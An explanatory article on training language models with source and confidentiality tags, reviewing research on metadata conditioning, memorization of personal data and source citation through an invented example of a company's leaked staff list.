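# Training language models with source and confidentiality tags so that they keep track of where their knowledge came from

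## Why would a model need to know where its training data came from?

Source and confidentiality tags are short labels that developers attach to the text on which they train a language model. A source tag states where a document came from, such as a web address, and a confidentiality tag states who may learn its contents. Both are meant to address a gap in ordinary training, in which a model learns from text from millions of places but usually keeps no record of which place supplied what. The argument for tags is that a model with such a record could repeat what a public page says and hold back what came from a leaked file. Most experiments with tags have had other aims, such as cheaper training, control over style and the citing of sources. Few have tested whether a tag can keep information confidential.

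### How a phone number gets into a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one. Given any sequence of tokens x, it computes a probability for each possible next token, written p(· | x). To produce text, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

Training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers from which the model computes those probabilities. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorization, describe three stages. In pretraining the model predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it, over a huge collection of web pages, books and other text. Supervised fine-tuning continues on a smaller, chosen set of prompts paired with the responses that the developers want. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model toward the kind of answer that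 human raters preferred. Much of what a model can say about the world enters during pretraining, where the quantity to minimize, for a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, and the sum runs over every position t in the document. The loss L is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next.

An invented company, Norland Freight, has a public contact page that reads "Call our depot on 555-0142". Knowing the rules of English doesn't help a model predict those digits, so training can lower the loss on them only by changing the weights to make them likely after "Call our depot on". If the page appears often enough in the training text, the model memorizes the number, meaning that someone can later recover it from the weights.

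*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two forms of memorization that matter most here, verbatim and factual. In verbatim memorization, the model reproduces a run of training tokens exactly, for example by completing "Call our depot on" with the right digits. Researchers test for it by giving the model the first part of a training text and checking whether it generates the rest; the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls text that passes this test "discoverably memorized". In factual memorization, the model reproduces the content in different words, for example by giving the same digits when someone asks how to reach Norland Freight. Researchers test for it by asking questions about facts that the model has seen only in documents. Models often learn facts without memorizing the source documents verbatim, as Kirchenbauer and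 colleagues point out, so a check for copied passages can miss much of what a model could disclose.

Models store contact details this way. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested Pythia, a family of openly released models, on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Given the tokens that preceded each item in its original document, the version with 6.9 billion weights reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the version with 160 million weights reproduced 2.7%. Such figures are lower bounds on what the weights contain because, as Hartmann and colleagues explain, researchers can count only what their current methods recover. Extraction, the recovery of memorized content through a model's outputs, also works on models that companies have deployed for public use.

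### What happens to the page's address

People who assemble web corpora usually record the source of each page. For example, the *FineWeb Datasheet* describes a large public corpus that the company Hugging Face built from the web archive Common Crawl, and its sample record has a dessert recipe in one field and the address of the recipe page in another. Standard pretraining uses only the text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) note in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that this treats a joke about Apple's chief executive and a biography of him as equivalent samples, although any human reader would weigh them by where they appeared.

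"Standard" here means the practice in published recipes. How a particular company handles addresses is harder to establish. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of developers' disclosures about 41 models in 17 families, points out that naming Common Crawl as a source doesn't reveal which material a developer selected or how the developer transformed it.

The second document in the example is a forum post containing Norland's stolen staff list. One line reads "M. Okafor, night dispatch, 555-0142". The crawler collects the post along with the contact page. The usual cleaning may let it through. For example, the FineWeb datasheet says that its pipeline anonymizes email addresses and public IP addresses, but doesn't mention phone numbers.

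The loss given above depends on each document's tokens and has no term for its source. If we swapped the two addresses in the database, so that the contact page had the forum's address and the staff list had Norland's, and trained again with the same random seed and document order, every update and every final weight would be the same. The model can therefore learn where its knowledge came from only through the text itself.

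A table of names under the heading "internal" looks different from a contact page, and a model can learn that such tables tend to be private. But that hint is in the document, and a user who asks for the number of Norland's depot doesn't supply the document. Both documents have also pushed the same weights toward the same seven digits. The leaked copy may even be why the model memorized the number, since repetition in the training text is, according to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the best-supported cause of extractable memorization. The model has no way to tell which copy it learned from.

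The right answer depends on where the model saw the number. If the number appeared only on the contact page, refusing to give it doesn't help the caller and protects nobody. If it appeared only in the stolen list, giving it spreads stolen information. If it appeared in both, the model can safely give it as the depot's number, but giving it as Okafor's number discloses something that only the leak contained. Hartmann and colleagues describe earlier work that attributes the privacy harm to this kind of link between a piece of information and a person. The whole statement, that this person answers this line, therefore needs a source, because a record attached to the digits alone would be too coarse.

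A model can't decide what to disclose from the type of data alone. Hartmann and colleagues observe that some information meant for public use has the same structure as private data, such as the phone numbers of emergency services or a company's support address. If a model never gave out phone numbers, people couldn't get emergency numbers from it, but if it always gave them out, it would also disclose the numbers on a staff list.

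Developers already ask their models to distinguish public information from private information. The Model Spec published by OpenAI (2025), a statement of how its models should behave, has the assistant give out a public official's office number but not their personal one. In another example, a user asks for the contact and financial details of everyone who works at a company, and the approved answer leaves out social security and credit card numbers "even if they've leaked online". (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the privacy rules.) The type of data is reason enough to refuse to give a social security number. But an office number and a personal number look the same, so a model answering from memory needs other information to tell them apart. Even a perfect record of sources would leave hard cases, because privacy depends on context.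 *Hubble* (2025) notes that people still have expectations of privacy about facts that are already public.

Losing track of where knowledge came from also causes errors when nothing is confidential. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, give the example of a model that says the school year starts in September, which is right for the United States but wrong for Australia. The model has probably memorized both dates, but its training never taught it which date belongs to which country.

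### Secrets in the prompt and secrets in the weights

A model can also receive the staff list in its prompt, the text it is given when someone runs it. The prompt often includes instructions and files that the user never sees. If Norland builds an assistant for its dispatchers, it can put the list in the prompt under the line "internal, do not read out to callers". The model then has both the list and the warning available as it writes its answer. It may still reveal the list, but it has the information it needs to keep the list confidential.

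OpenAI encourages developers to mark which parts of their messages are privileged and which are shareable, and wants the model to lean toward confidentiality when a message has no label. That default can work for a prompt, which is short and comes from a known party. But a model that applied it to its weights could not share anything it learned in training, because nothing in the weights has a label. A number from the staff list is stored there as small changes to many parameters that also serve other purposes. Deleting the source after training doesn't remove the information from the weights either. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accidentally publishes a cryptographic key and removes it soon afterwards. A model that trained on the page in the meantime may retain the key indefinitely.

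Models do keep track of whether an answer came from the prompt or from their weights. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered did not change the reports. But when the researchers swapped in the model's internal state over the same question and answer from a different run, every report switched to match that run. The reports evidently relied on a trace left in the internal state when the model answered. The experiment used only runs in which the model had first answered and reported as expected, so it explains how such reports arise but not how often they are right. The trace also distinguishes only between the document in the prompt and the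 weights as a whole, so it does not indicate which training document lies behind an answer from the weights.

A model's weights can keep some trace of when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small model on six datasets, one after another, about people identified only by made-up names. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations could then distinguish names in the first dataset from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After some further fine-tuning, the model itself could state the training stage in which a name had appeared, with about 80% accuracy. The trace reflected the order of training, and when the six datasets were mixed together from the start, the classifier's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Pretraining that shuffles contact pages and leaked lists together resembles the mixed condition,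 so this trace is unlikely to distinguish them. If a company instead fine-tuned a model on its confidential files in one separate, final stage, the order of training might serve as a proxy for the source.

A language model can store secrets in its weights without a record of where they came from or whether they are confidential. Source and confidentiality tags are meant to supply this information during training, while each document is still in the same database row as the record of its origin.

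### Three meanings of "retaining provenance"

Claims that a model retains provenance can refer to any of three abilities, and the experiments that test them look quite different.

One reason is so that the model can behave differently when shown a tag. Gao and colleagues placed each page's domain name in front of its text during most of pretraining. When they later put Wikipedia's domain in front of the model's output, the model generated less toxic text than it did with no tag. Mukherjee and colleagues similarly tagged pretraining text with addresses and countries, then measured how often a model's preference between two answers moved the right way when the country in the prompt changed. For their largest models the rate was 24.1% with tagged pretraining and 21.4% without, so the tags helped but most pairs still failed. In both experiments the model was given the tag and did not have to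 work out where anything came from. Gao and colleagues also improved scores on common-knowledge questions with an address they had invented, factquizmaster.com, so that improvement cannot have come from recalling a real source.

Another reason is to name the source of a fact, which requires the model to produce the tag when given a question. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, call models "often oblivious" to the sources of what they learned. To address this, they inserted an identifier into every training document and then fine-tuned the model to cite it. On a corpus of invented biographies, the model learned to cite with reasonable accuracy, even for documents that the fine-tuning had not covered. Success with supplied tags does not carry over to citation, because a tag placed in front of a document teaches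 the model p(text | tag), while citation requires p(tag | text). Gao and colleagues left the tags out of the loss, so their models were never trained to produce one.

The remaining ability is to decide whether to disclose information based on its source. A model with this ability would give out Norland's depot number but decline to say which line Okafor answers, even though the caller mentions no source and would like an answer. Citing correctly is not enough, because "555-0142, according to the leaked staff list" cites the source correctly and still discloses the number. Khalifa and colleagues scored their models on citation, and the models had nothing to withhold.

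Withholding alone also proves little, since a model that refuses to give out any phone number would keep Okafor's private too. To show that the source determines whether the model answers, a test has to hold the kind of information fixed, vary only where the model learned it, and count wrongful refusals as well as leaks.

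## How are source tags put into pretraining?

Developers usually put a source tag, such as a page's web address, in front of the document, so that the model can use it when predicting each word. Researchers call this metadata conditioning. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a model with 1.63 billion weights to control the style and content of its text. Every sequence in the 140 GB of training text began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia or Amazon reviews, and some web pages also began with their full address. Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a horror story with one code and a product review with another. But users always had to choose a code.

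Gao and colleagues removed that requirement with a recipe they call MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown). They wanted to train a better model on the same amount of text, and they tested it on benchmarks of general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They did not test whether tags keep information confidential, though a developer could add confidentiality tags to pretraining the same way.

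### The MeCo recipe

Gao and colleagues put only the domain name from each page's address before the page's text. The training text for a Wikipedia article begins with the line "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line and the article. Norland's contact page might begin with "URL: norlandfreight.example", and the forum post containing the stolen staff list with "URL: leakforum.example". The tag is made of ordinary tokens, so the model's architecture doesn't change.

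For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T and a tag m, the quantity to minimize becomes

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | m, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum covers the T positions of the document but not those of the tag, which is called loss masking. The tag appears only to the right of the bar, as part of the context for predicting the next token. It still affects training, because the model uses it for every prediction that follows, and each update adjusts how it does this. With tags, swapping the addresses of Norland's two pages would change the context before each digit of the phone number, and so change the weights.

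Including the tag in the loss would add the term −log p_θ(m). At the start of a document, the model has no context for predicting the domain, so this term can teach it little except how common each domain is. Even the most common domain in Gao and colleagues' main corpus, en.wikipedia.org, supplies only about 0.26% of the documents. In preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues found that training on the tag slightly lowered benchmark scores.

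Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Step 3.5 Flash*, changed the rule partway through training a much larger model, with 196 billion weights. Their tags state a document's type, language, subject domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, they trained the model to produce both the tags and the text, and after that they masked the tags. They hypothesize that the model had by then learned to use the tags, so the rest of training could go entirely to the text.

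To use hardware efficiently, developers pack several short documents into one long sequence, which in MeCo is 8,192 tokens. Attention, the mechanism that lets one token's prediction depend on previous tokens, normally covers everything earlier in the sequence, including other documents. If the contact page and the forum post were in the same sequence, the model's prediction of the staff list could depend on Norland's tag as well as the forum's. Gao and colleagues therefore switch off attention between documents. They also start every sequence at the beginning of a document, which means discarding some text that doesn't fit.

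Switching off this attention made training 25% faster for a model with 1.6 billion weights. It raised the benchmark average of a model trained without tags from 55.0 to 55.7, but made almost no difference with MeCo (56.6 and 56.7). Gao and colleagues suggest that the tags already help the model handle unrelated neighboring documents. The averages don't measure whether a model sometimes links a fact to a neighboring document's tag, which is the error that would matter for confidentiality.

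For the last 10% of training, called the cooldown, Gao and colleagues remove the tags and continue on plain documents. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stays on the same schedule and has by then fallen most of the way to its final value. The optimizer, which computes the updates, keeps its running averages from the tagged phase. In the main experiment, the model trained on 144 billion tokens with tags, then on 16 billion without, drawn from a different part of the corpus. Cooldowns of 10% and 20% gave similar average scores (56.7 and 56.8), and a 30% cooldown gave a lower one (56.2).

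If the tags marked confidential text, a developer would have to keep leaked files out of the cooldown, because the documents in that last tenth of training have no tags.

### How much of the text should have tags?

To find out whether the cooldown was necessary, Gao and colleagues trained four models with 1.6 billion weights on 160 billion tokens each. They then tested all four without tags on ten benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

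| Training text | Ten-task average | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 55.7 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| Tags throughout | 50.3 | 37.2 | 28.8 |
| 90% with tags, 10% without, mixed | 56.4 | 63.7 | 43.1 |
| 90% with tags, then 10% without (MeCo) | 56.7 | 63.8 | 44.1 |

The MeCo average equals that of a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens, so the tags reduced the data needed by a third. Using tags throughout training, however, lowered the average by 5.4 points. CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge account for about three quarters of the drop, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 41.0. Since a fairly short stretch of untagged text prevented the drop, the model had probably learned the relevant facts but could not use them properly without a tag.

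Part of the explanation is simple. A model that always has a tag in training never makes a prediction without one, so nothing in the loss controls what it does when the tag is missing. But the tags can also weaken a skill that the model needs. For a prompt x and a continuation y, we can write

p(y | x) = Σₘ p(y | x, m) p(m | x)

where the sum runs over possible tags m. The last factor, p(m | x), is how likely each source is given the prompt. The other factor is how the text would continue if it came from that source. A model without tags has to learn both, at least implicitly, because it can predict a page better once it has worked out whether it is reading an encyclopedia or a forum. A tag gives that answer away. The model can then concentrate on p(y | x, m), but it gets less practice at inferring the source.

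Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, demonstrated this with artificial languages. They made 32 grammars from five two-way choices and used them to generate training sequences. Half of the sequences had a tag stating some or all of the choices, and the other half had a blank tag. They tested whether each model could grammatically complete a sequence from its first few tokens, without a tag. Given five tokens, the model trained without tags succeeded 81% of the time and the one trained with full tags never did. Given 25 tokens, the model trained without tags succeeded 82% of the time and the one trained with full tags 83%. They also trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with detailed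 tags, but after 50 or 100 tokens, most of the gap between those models and the one trained without tags had disappeared.

Half of the training text in that experiment had no tag, so including untagged text doesn't fully solve the problem. Short prompts also can't fully explain Gao and colleagues' result, because their benchmark prompts included five worked examples before each question, which gives a model plenty of text to go on. Their model trained on fully tagged text probably did worse mainly because it had never seen untagged text. For disclosure, though, short prompts are normal, since someone who asks for Norland's phone number types a few words and supplies no tag.

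Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a similar pattern with real web pages. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and put the full URL in front of 90% of the text. They left the tag space empty for the other 10%, which was spread evenly through training. Developers can therefore use any intermediate version of the model without tags, whereas MeCo needs a cooldown first. With five worked examples in the prompt, the tagged model averaged 47.8 on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for the standard model. With no examples, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7.

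They also tried MeCo and could not reproduce its advantage. Its average was 46.7 with examples, the same as standard training, and 46.2 without. They suggest that differences in data, models and evaluation software may explain this. Gao and colleagues ran each setup only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last 10% of the standard run on different data, and the average varied by about 0.1 points. This doesn't measure variation from the first 90%. The 5.4-point harm from tagging everything is much too large to be noise of this kind. The 0.3-point advantage of a cooldown over mixing is far less certain, especially as mixing did better in Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's experiments.

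### What should the tag contain?

Gao and colleagues compared addresses of varying specificity. Full addresses did about as well as domain names (average scores of 56.8 and 56.7), but the ending alone, such as "org", did worse (56.2). Replacing each domain name with a random string didn't change the average, so the labels evidently didn't need to be meaningful, as long as pages from the same source had the same one.

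Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, split the address differently, using the same model size and amount of data as Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi. The full address gave an average score of 47.7, the domain alone 47.2, and the path after the domain 46.9. The opening "https://" gave 46.6, about the same as no tag. Yet the path lowered the training loss almost as fast as the full address. The researchers attribute this to copying, because a path often summarizes the page and the model can reuse its words. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use a source. A path may also contain information that a confidentiality tag should protect, such as a person's name.

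Tags can also describe a document's content or quality. In *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, a proposal from the open-data organization LAION, Rallio (2023) suggested having a model write descriptive tags and a short synopsis for every training example. Gao and colleagues tried using topics of a few words, written by another model, as tags and got an average of 56.6, close to the result with domains. But writing the topics took about 1,500 hours of processor time, roughly as much as training the model itself.

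Detail matters for these tags too. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues compared a three-level quality score with a two-digit one, and 576 fixed combinations of topic and format with free descriptions. When they put the tag before the text, only the detailed versions helped. A model trained with full addresses or two-digit scores needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion, and one trained with free descriptions needed 80 billion.

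Some of the benefit may not depend on information about the document. When the same researchers used five new tokens that were identical for every document, the average still rose from 46.7 to 47.1. The model's attention to these tokens differed between high-quality and low-quality text, so it had apparently used them to sort documents by quality. Faster learning alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has linked its knowledge to a source.

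A developer might want to tag a document with both its source and its confidentiality. Mukherjee and colleagues used tags with several fields, giving the address, country and continent before the title. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that addresses and detailed quality scores each helped on their own, but a model trained with both learned faster at first and ended up about level with one trained without tags. No such experiment has paired an address with a confidentiality tag, so we don't know whether the two would interfere with each other.

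### Where should the tag go?

A tag can also come after the text. Masking it would then make it useless, because no later token of the document could draw on it. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues therefore included appended tags in the loss, which adds the term

− log p_θ(m | x₁, …, x_T)

When the tag comes after the text, the model has to predict it from the whole document. For comparison, the researchers masked the tags they put before the text. The table gives each setup's average score on nine benchmarks, where standard training scored 46.7. For each setup that beat standard training, they averaged three runs.

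| Tag | Before the text, masked | After the text, in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 | 46.7 |

Addresses helped much more before the text than after it. Among tags placed after the text, free-form descriptions of topic and format did best, saving about 20% of the training tokens. Two-digit quality scores helped less than three-level ones when placed after the text, even though the model learned to predict them accurately. The researchers suspect that it learned the scores too much at the expense of other skills. To test this, they trained classifiers on the models' internal activations. The model with two-digit scores was slightly better than the one with three-level scores at representing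 quality and worse at representing topic, which fits their explanation.

Predicting a tag from the text is closer to what citation requires, so Khalifa and colleagues also tried repeating a document's identifier within its text. In a long document, a tag at the top may be outside the model's context window by the time the model reaches the end. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues split long documents into several sequences and attached the tag to each one.

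One tag per document can also be too coarse. If a Norland employee wrote a public blog post and pasted in the line about Okafor from the staff list, a tag for the whole post would cover both that line and the harmless text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put a tag before every sentence, or before every line of computer code, and found that this worked "substantially better" than one tag per document. They used small models, with 124 million weights, and included the tags in the loss. Each tag marked a segment as good or bad according to an automatic score. In one experiment, the score counted items of personal information such as phone numbers and email addresses. Such a tag is close to a sensitivity label, but it depends only on what a sentence contains, not on where it came from.

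*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also labels short segments, but supplies the labels through a separate input channel that the text cannot alter. In MeCo, by contrast, the tag is ordinary text, so anyone who can write the beginning of a prompt can write a tag.

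## Does a source tag change what the model says?

A source tag can change a model's output, but in most experiments the change is small. Researchers test this by putting a tag before the prompt, which Gao and colleagues call conditional inference, and comparing the output with the output without the tag. The tests have covered benchmark scores, the toxicity of generated text and the choice between facts that hold in different countries. None measured whether a tag makes a model keep information confidential.

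To show that training with tags matters, researchers have to give the same tags to a control model trained without them. Ordinary web pages also contain web addresses, so even the control model may have learned that "wikipedia.org" tends to appear near encyclopedic text.

### Adding an address to a question

Gao and colleagues made up web addresses to suit their ten benchmarks, such as www.socialskillsassessment.com for questions about social situations. They didn't test alternatives, to avoid fitting the addresses to the test questions. They gave the addresses to two models with 1.6 billion weights, one trained with MeCo and one trained the standard way. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, and the standard model's from 55.7 to 55.8. The MeCo model therefore still responded to tags after its cooldown.

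The gain of 0.5 points is small, and some individual scores changed by about the same amount in both models. The address added 1.4 points for the MeCo model and 1.3 for the standard one on CommonsenseQA, and 1.6 and 1.9 on TruthfulQA. On these two benchmarks, the words in the address probably had an effect that didn't depend on training with tags.

The prompts in that test included five worked examples, which already show a model what kind of answer to give. The address made more difference without examples. Gao and colleagues gave the MeCo model the addresses of two real sites, the trivia site Fact Monster and the anonymous message board 4chan, which is known for offensive posts.

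| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 | 43.2 | 69.6 |
| boards.4chan.org | 53.6 | 47.8 | 41.1 | 66.7 |
| www.factmonster.com | 60.9 | 52.4 | 45.7 | 70.7 |

The gap of 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA is the largest effect of an address in these experiments. But Gao and colleagues did not report this test for the standard model, so we don't know how much of the gap depends on training with tags. In their introduction, they attribute the gain of about 6 points over using no address to the invented site factquizmaster.com, but in their detailed results the gain is for the real site factmonster.com. They used the invented address for OpenBookQA with five examples, where it raised the score only from 51.2 to 51.6.

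### Less toxic text with a Wikipedia tag

To measure toxicity, Gao and colleagues had each model write 4,096 passages of 10 to 128 tokens. The model started from either the tag en.wikipedia.org or only the token that marks the beginning of a text. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.9, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The classifier Detoxify scored each passage for general toxicity and for narrower categories such as obscenity and insults. The version they used was trained on nearly 2 million human-labeled comments.

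The Wikipedia tag lowered the average toxicity score of both models, and lowered the MeCo model's more. Gao and colleagues describe the result as a several-fold reduction compared with using no tag.

The models in this test were free to write about anything. A Wikipedia tag makes encyclopedic text more likely, and encyclopedic text is rarely toxic. The test included no hostile prompts or questions that called for a toxic answer, so it doesn't show that a tag can stop a model from saying something a user has asked for. The same tag might reduce the number of phone numbers in freely written text, since encyclopedia articles contain few of them, but that would be little evidence of how the model would respond when a caller asks who answers 555-0142 at Norland.

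### Strengthening the effect of a tag

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi repeated conditional inference with their own models, using five worked examples. Supplying a suitable address raised the average score of the model trained with addresses from 47.8 to 48.3. For the model trained with topic and format labels, supplying suitable labels raised the average from 46.7 to 47.5. They then tried to strengthen the tags' effect with classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation.

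Before a model's output becomes probabilities, each possible next token has a raw score, called a logit. Let z₀ be the logits without a tag and zₘ the logits with tag m. The software samples the next token using

z = z₀ + γ(zₘ − z₀)

With γ = 0 the tag has no effect, and γ = 1 gives ordinary inference conditioned on the tag. Values above 1 exaggerate whatever difference the tag makes.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi gave their models the openings of 50 passages about health and 50 about history. The models continued each one for 64 tokens, and GPT-4o rated the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, plausibility and relevance. The amplified condition used γ = 1.5.

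| Tag and subject | Model | No tag | Tag | Amplified tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address, health | Trained with tags | 8.19 | 8.14 | 8.70 |
| | Standard | 7.98 | 7.79 | 8.12 |
| Topic and format, health | Trained with tags | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 |
| | Standard | 7.75 | 7.79 | 7.66 |
| Address, history | Trained with tags | 5.70 | 5.80 | 6.73 |
| | Standard | 4.88 | 5.60 | 6.45 |
| Topic and format, history | Trained with tags | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 |
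| | Standard | 5.19 | 5.95 | 6.04 |

Adding a tag barely changed the ratings of the models trained with tags, but amplifying the tag raised those ratings by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Training with tags helped most clearly for topic and format labels. The evidence for addresses is weaker, and on history an amplified address helped the standard model more than the tagged one. Amplifying a tag that stated a high quality score also worked better on the standard model for history, with a rating of 7.04 compared with 6.45 for the tagged model.

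Amplified tags can also change the facts a model states. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi gave a model a tag for a personal blog about fashion and beauty and had it complete "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". With γ = 2, the reason it generated was "his taste in makeup", and with γ = 4 it was too much jewelry. Another model, given the address of a medical news site, wrote that Paris was known for the discovery of insulin and the X-ray, though both were discovered elsewhere. Amplifying a tag enough to change answers reliably may therefore also make them false.

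### Faster training and better steering don't always go together

The labels that steered best in these experiments did not speed up training. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that full addresses sped up training, but a three-level quality score and their topic and format labels did not. Adding the quality score to the address removed the benefit and left the average at 46.1, compared with 46.7 for standard training.

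Training with addresses helped only when the prompt included worked examples. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi suggest this is because the model needs enough text to work out what kind of document it is reading, as Higuchi and colleagues had found. This may be why Gao and colleagues saw such a large effect from an address when they gave no examples, since the tag supplied information that a short question lacks.

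A user can also supply this information without a tag. Castillo and colleagues point out that when a model has to infer the source from the context, whoever writes the context controls the inference. A few sentences in the style of Reddit could make the model continue as if the text came from Reddit.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi concluded that only addresses speed up training, but Gao and colleagues found topics almost as useful. Most of this conflict is explained by how detailed the topic labels were. Gao and colleagues used freely written phrases, such as "technology leader biography", while Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi chose from 24 topics and 24 formats. When Fan, Hashemi and colleagues compared the two kinds of label, only the freely written kind helped, so the earlier conclusion was too broad. The fixed categories are still useful for steering, because a person has to choose a label and know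 what it will do.

### Do models need to understand the tag?

The training benefit came from grouping documents by source, not from the meaning of the addresses. Gao and colleagues got the same average score, 56.7, when they replaced each domain name with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0".

Labeling small sites also contributed to the benefit. When Gao and colleagues kept the names of only the most common 2% of domains, which cover 65% of the text, and labeled the rest "unknown", the average was 56.3. They suggest that grouping may help the model learn to give more weight to useful sources or organize what it learns better, but they did not test which explanation is right.

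A model can be steered with an invented address such as www.socialskillsassessment.com only through the words in the name, because it never saw the address in training. A model trained with random strings instead of addresses could not be steered this way, although someone who knew the string for Wikipedia might still use it to get encyclopedic text. Gao and colleagues reported no steering tests on that model.

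The meaning of a label such as "confidential" is essential, but in metadata conditioning a tag gets its meaning from the documents that follow it. If a developer puts "confidential" before Norland's staff list, training rewards the model for predicting Okafor's number after that word. The model learns what confidential documents look like, and a user who puts the same tag in a prompt could make the number more likely to appear. The model may also have learned from other text that people shouldn't repeat confidential information, but the training loss doesn't connect that to the model's own answers. A random string might speed up training equally well instead, and it would carry no instruction. The developer would have to train the model further to teach it what to do with tagged information.

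### Evidence from 2026

*KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) retested the MeCo model that Gao and colleagues had released. On a partly different set of ten benchmarks, customized addresses raised the model's average from 52.42 to 52.97, close to the original gain. This confirms the measurement, but it can't show whether a second training run would produce the same effect, because the weights were the same. The gains on individual benchmarks were less stable. The address lowered the TruthfulQA score from 36.3 to 36.1, where Gao and colleagues had seen a rise.

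Li and colleagues then trained that model on 8 billion more tokens, with tags stating each document's type of source, type of content and how long its information stays valid. Using tags chosen for each benchmark raised the new model's average benchmark score from 53.48 to 54.45. On 1,024 unseen documents, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 5.87 with the correct tag and 6.04 with a random one. The model had therefore learned some connection between tags and documents.

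The same model's truthfulness varied with the source in the tag. It scored 36.6 on TruthfulQA without a tag, 34.8 with a tag for a short-lived opinion on X, and 35.1 with one for 4chan. It scored 37.9 with a tag for official documentation and 40.4 with one for an official FAQ. The source's reliability probably explains only part of this variation, since the scores for the two official sources differ by more than the scores for X and no tag. The FAQ tag may also help because it matches TruthfulQA's question format. Li and colleagues reported no results for these tags on a model trained without them.

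Mukherjee and colleagues did include that control. Their test has 1,700 questions that don't name a country, such as which agency releases census numbers, and each has different correct answers in two countries. The table shows how often the model's preference moved the right way for both countries. Both models in each row had the same country and continent tags in the prompt.

| Model size | Trained without tags | Trained with tags |
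|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion weights | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with tags helped models of both sizes switch between facts, but most of the switching did not depend on it. A larger model trained without tags switched almost three times as often as a smaller model trained with them. Having the country in the prompt and using a larger model therefore mattered more for choosing between facts than tagging the training text.

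These are still small models. Gao and colleagues found that MeCo improved untagged scores in models with up to 8 billion weights, and at that size the average rose from 57.8 to 58.4, but they tested conditional inference only at 1.6 billion. A developer has used tags in a much larger model, *Step 3.5 Flash*, but the appendix describing them doesn't compare it with an untagged model or test tags at inference, so it doesn't replicate the steering results. Most of the steering comparisons also rest on a single training run for each setup, and they use mainly English text.

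The models people use are usually trained further after pretraining, and Gao and colleagues did not study how that affects their tags. Castillo and colleagues come closest. They pretrained a model with 3 billion weights on labels for concepts in the text, fine-tuned it on conversations and found that the labels still steered it. In a test of 100 concepts, it expressed the requested concept more strongly than Pythia, a similar-sized model, did when steered by ordinary prompts. But their fine-tuning data included 140 million tokens of conversations that demonstrated steering, so fine-tuning continued to train this skill. When they fine-tuned Pythia on such conversations, with the concept named in the prompt, it followed the concept even more strongly, although it had not been pretrained with labels.

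## Can a model name the source of what it knows?

Small language models can learn to name the training document behind an answer, but in the published experiments they often name the wrong one. This ability matters for disclosure because a caller who types "Who answers 555-0142?" supplies no tag. To treat Okafor's line differently from the depot's number, the model must identify the fact's source before it can use that source to decide whether to answer. The experiments in this section tested citation but not withholding.

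### Why a tag in front of the text isn't enough

Metadata conditioning trains a model to predict text from its source tag, but citation requires predicting the tag from the text. Training on the forum post never rewards the model for predicting "leakforum.example" after a line of the staff list. Including the tag in the loss doesn't change this, because the model still predicts the tag before it has seen any of the document.

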